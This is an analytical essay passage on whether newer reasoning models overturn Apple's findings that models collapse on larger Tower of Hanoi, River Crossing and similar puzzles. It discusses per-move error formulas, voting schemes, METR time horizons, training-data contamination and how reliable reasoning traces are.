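A full rerun of Apple's study, with all four puzzles and the original prompts on the leading models of 2026, is hard to find in the research literature. Utsho and colleagues come closest, but they leave out Blocks World. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) includes all four puzzles, but it tests T5 and GPT-2, small language models that predate reasoning models. After training on Blocks World, T5 solved 97% of test puzzles and 81% of larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, it solved 11% of test puzzles and none of the larger ones. These results show what small networks can learn from examples, and have no bearing on whether o3 would have kept solving puzzles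 at sizes where o3-mini failed.

The gap in the evidence is widest for o3, the model that people who make the objection name most often. None of the move-by-move experiments in the table includes it, and in Lawsen's test it wrote a program instead of listing the moves.

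## What a newer model's result can show about Apple's conclusion

If o3 solved the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi every time with Apple's original prompts, that would not change Apple's measurements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Only a fault in the test could invalidate the failures Apple recorded for those models, as happened with the river-crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve.

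The claim that frontier reasoning models collapse is easier to refute, depending on how one reads it. The abstract places the collapse "beyond certain complexities" and gives no size. Read loosely, the claim is that every model fails at some size, so a model that reaches eleven disks instead of eight is just another example. Read more strictly, it is that the best models of the day failed on puzzles about as small as those in the paper, and a single leading model that solved them would refute it. The date of that model matters, though. If o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve them, Apple misjudged the frontier of June 2025. If only a model from late 2026 can, the frontier may have moved since then. If o3 failed as well, people who raise the objection would lose their favourite example.

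The suggestion of "fundamental barriers" is the hardest to test. It is consistent with newer models solving larger puzzles, as long as they too fail when the puzzles get large enough. Refuting it would require showing that the collapse point had disappeared, and no finite test can quite show that. A model that solves every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to twelve disks may still fail at thirteen, where the answer alone would exceed Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens. A newer model's failure wouldn't prove the barrier either, because the next model may succeed.

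### How far fewer errors move the collapse point

A calculation shows how much a collapse point can move without any change in the kind of system. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of earlier moves. A tower of N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so the chance that the model gets every move right is p^(2^N − 1).

| Chance that a move is right | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 12 disks (4,095 moves) |
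|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 73% | 8% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.9999 | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

Two models may use the same method on the Tower of Hanoi and still get very different results because one makes fewer mistakes. A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong seems to lose the ability to solve the puzzle at about eight disks, while one that gets one move in ten thousand wrong solves it with ten disks nine times out of ten.

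*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the length H at which the success rate falls to s: H = ln(s)/ln(p). For the three models in the table, the success rate falls to 50% at about 69, 693 and 6,931 moves. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore complete a list ten times as long at the same success rate, which adds a little over three disks in Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, where the number of moves grows with the square of the number of checkers, the same improvement would roughly triple the number of checkers a model can handle.

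As long as p is below 1, the collapse point moves but never disappears. The same is true of a person working with a pencil, so if the barrier is only this, it is not specific to language models. Iman Mirzadeh, who led the Apple study with Shojaee, anticipated this reply in a message that Marcus printed in Communications of the ACM. He said the argument was not that humans have no limits. It was based on the models' reasoning traces and on their failure to benefit from a supplied solution procedure, which to him showed a process that is "not logical and intelligent".

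The formula suggests a more ordinary explanation for the recipe result. If the model already knew the method but made mistakes in carrying it out, giving it the recipe would not change p.

Sinha and colleagues tested this kind of execution separately. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to every word, then a list of words, and asked for the total. The task required no planning or recall from training. The longest list that Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up in one answer with at least 80% accuracy took 120 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after Apple's paper, reached 2,176. If each step were a disk move, 120 would be enough to solve the puzzle with six disks and 2,176 would be enough for eleven. Addition is easier to split up than the puzzle, because a model can add numbers in any order. Still, the newer model clearly went many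 times further than its rivals on the same task.

### Where Apple's results depart from the formula

Apple's own data only partly fit the formula. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so it should roughly square the success rate. DeepSeek-R1's results were about what the formula predicts. Its 18.2% success rate at eight disks implies about 3% at nine, and at that rate all 25 attempts would quite often fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell much faster than the formula predicts. By Marcus's reading of the chart, it scored somewhat under 80% at seven disks. A score of 75% would imply about 56% at eight, but it solved almost none.

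The position of the first wrong move is harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only a little more than half the time. Claude solved it almost every time, so its moves must have become less reliable as the number of disks grew.

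Shojaee and colleagues also report that Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves on ten disks but went wrong before move 50 on twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the whole shortest solution for ten, because the solver first has to move the ten smallest disks to the same peg as in the ten-disk puzzle. Claude was therefore failing on moves that it could get right when the tower was smaller. Chance may account for some of this, since the place of the first error varies widely from run to run. Claude may also have been more likely to stop working through the moves when the full list looked too long, as it did when Chan tested it. The formula doesn't account for a model giving up, so it doesn't explain why the thinking traces shrank either.

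River Crossing fits the formula worst. With three pairs, the first error came as early as move 4 of 11. If that was typical, the model got about one move in four wrong, though it could make 31 correct moves in a row in Tower of Hanoi. The formula can fit this result if each puzzle has its own p, but then we need to explain why p differs between puzzles.

In a reasoning trace in the revised appendix, Claude tries to take two pairs across the river, which needs only five trips. It rejects the correct opening because it wrongly treats an agent as having left the bank. It then settles on a plan that breaks the rule on the third trip and labels the plan valid. The prompt's worked example was a correct solution to the same puzzle. One trace proves little, but the failure looks like an error in handling the rule rather than a slip in a long routine. If so, a newer model that solves River Crossing,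 as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a two-person boat, has improved in a way that solving Tower of Hanoi with two more disks would not show.

R1's collapse when Apple removed the randomness from token choice also counts against taking p literally as random chance. The Tower of Hanoi result, where the collapse came one disk sooner, is weaker evidence. Without randomness, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time, so 25 attempts amount to little more than one, and a model that succeeds in 18% of its random attempts will probably fail that one. The gap was much wider in Blocks World, where R1 failed from four blocks onward without randomness but solved 44.1% of attempts at four blocks with it and did not collapse until thirty. It seems that R1's preferred token is wrong at some steps and that a little randomness helps it choose a different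 one.

So the errors are not independent. When a single error spoils the whole answer, anything after the first wrong move doesn't affect the score, and if errors cluster, more runs will have none for the same average error rate. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* argues that dependence can only make matters worse, because one error makes the next more likely, but that is wrong for tasks scored this way.

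Raju and Netrapalli found that the independent-error formula fit their data poorly. Their own formula, in which noise builds up over the length of the text, predicts accuracy close to 100% on short lists and a faster fall after that. Starting again from 75% at seven disks, with their parameter q set to 2, it predicts almost 100% at five disks and about 29% at eight. This is closer to Claude's results, but the predicted decline is still too gradual. They conclude that accumulated noise, not a failure of reasoning, causes the collapse. A good fit is only modest support for that, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, apparently because the model changed its method with the length of the numbers. When the prompt imposed one method, the formula worked again. Apple had criticized much the same inconsistency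 across puzzle sizes.

The growing text seems to be part of the problem. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) called the model separately for each disk move, showing it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The error rate then stayed almost level as they added disks. Of the commercial models they compared, o3-mini, whose accuracy had collapsed in Apple's test, had the lowest error rate.

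"Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors" used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper model without reasoning training, for its 20-disk run and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability 0.999 and the errors are independent, the wrong move wins about once in a billion moves. A run of a million moves then succeeds about 99.9% of the time, whereas without voting it would have practically no chance. The collapse point therefore depends heavily on how people use a model, and a newer model is only one way to shift it. The claim about barriers depends on whether a model can do this sort of checking inside its own reasoning, which the models Apple tested mostly could not.

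### Whether a moving limit matters

Marcus replied to the objection in June 2025, granting that bigger models might well do better. He had seen one report that o3-pro could solve at least one of the puzzles some of the time. But he argued that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which problem. Success at six disks gave an "illusion of mastery" that was gone by eight, so users would have to test everything, with little assurance that a model that solved one size would solve the next. He added that a better score may come from training on that very problem, and that outsiders can't tell whether it did.

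This is a strong point about reliability but a weaker reason to ignore newer models, because people can forecast a limit that moves steadily. Meyerson and colleagues did so on a small scale. They measured the error rate on a sample of moves, calculated how many votes a million moves would need, and then ran the whole puzzle successfully. They had the advantage of a task where the right move is always known, which is true of few real jobs.

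Even forecasters who expect the limit of what models can do to move can underestimate how fast it will. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a prediction about models' time horizons, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours, and Cotra's central guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about twelve hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecaster who had treated January's limit as fixed would have been much further off than Cotra.

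Marcus's worry about training data is harder to answer. Apple chose puzzles partly to avoid leaked test questions, but its paper made those puzzles famous. Models trained since June 2025 may have learned from the paper, its prompts and many worked solutions. One reader commented under the essay in Communications of the ACM that a model had solved the puzzle with nine disks and animated the result, then asked whether OpenAI had tweaked it to do so. (The animation suggests that the model was writing code.) If a company did train on these puzzles, its model's success would still refute the strict claim that frontier models fail at those sizes, but it would provide very little evidence about general reasoning.

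o3 and the first Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the paper, so its fame can't explain their results. Raju and Netrapalli's tests offer some further reassurance about Gemini, which beat R1 on relabelled towers. The pattern was similar on tasks no model could have memorised, such as reversing a list of arbitrary numbers. For later models, tests with renamed disks, unusual starting positions or unfamiliar puzzles would be more useful than rerunning Apple's prompts.

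### Evidence from mathematics and longer tasks

New mathematics is largely free of the training-data problem, because nobody has published the answer. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reached the result by reasoning, without using Lean, a program that checks proofs. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that such models cannot reason beyond familiar examples.

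A newer model's proof is weaker evidence about Apple's longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The hard part of such a proof is finding the idea, and false starts don't count against the final result. A ten-disk tower requires 1,023 easy moves without a mistake. A model could therefore be excellent at finding proofs and still be poor at completing long sequences of moves without error.

METR's latest results have a similar limitation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at tasks relevant to AI research. On these tasks, models can run programs, notice errors and try again, all of which Apple ruled out. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every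 four months on METR's original chart, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But progress was uneven. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks that METR's measure overstates what the models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both sets of numbers can be right if benchmarks are tidier than real jobs, but neither measures how many disks a model can move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

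Bubeck goes further than most people who make the older-models objection. He told Quanta that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He said models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have this quirk. If he is right about the quirk, the collapse never reflected a fundamental limit. But the Quanta essay gives no test results to support him, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's findings.

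Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same progress. He says Apple exposed an "inference horizon", the length to which a model's training lets it follow a procedure, and that newer models have extended it unevenly. He thinks they have mostly absorbed more examples rather than learned the underlying algorithm. But a model that had learned the algorithm and made occasional errors would also have a horizon, so a longer horizon doesn't show whether a model has learned it. The pattern of errors is more informative, and Claude's early failures on twelve disks give Kambhampati's view some support.

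Reading the models' reasoning may not settle the question either. Kambhampati's group replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and found that performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. If the written steps don't reliably show what a model computes, they are weak evidence both for OpenAI's claim that its model reasons as a human would and for Mirzadeh's claim that the process is illogical. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, prefers to ask whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever that ability is called. Apple's puzzles can measure this in a new model, as long as the model has to write out the moves itself.
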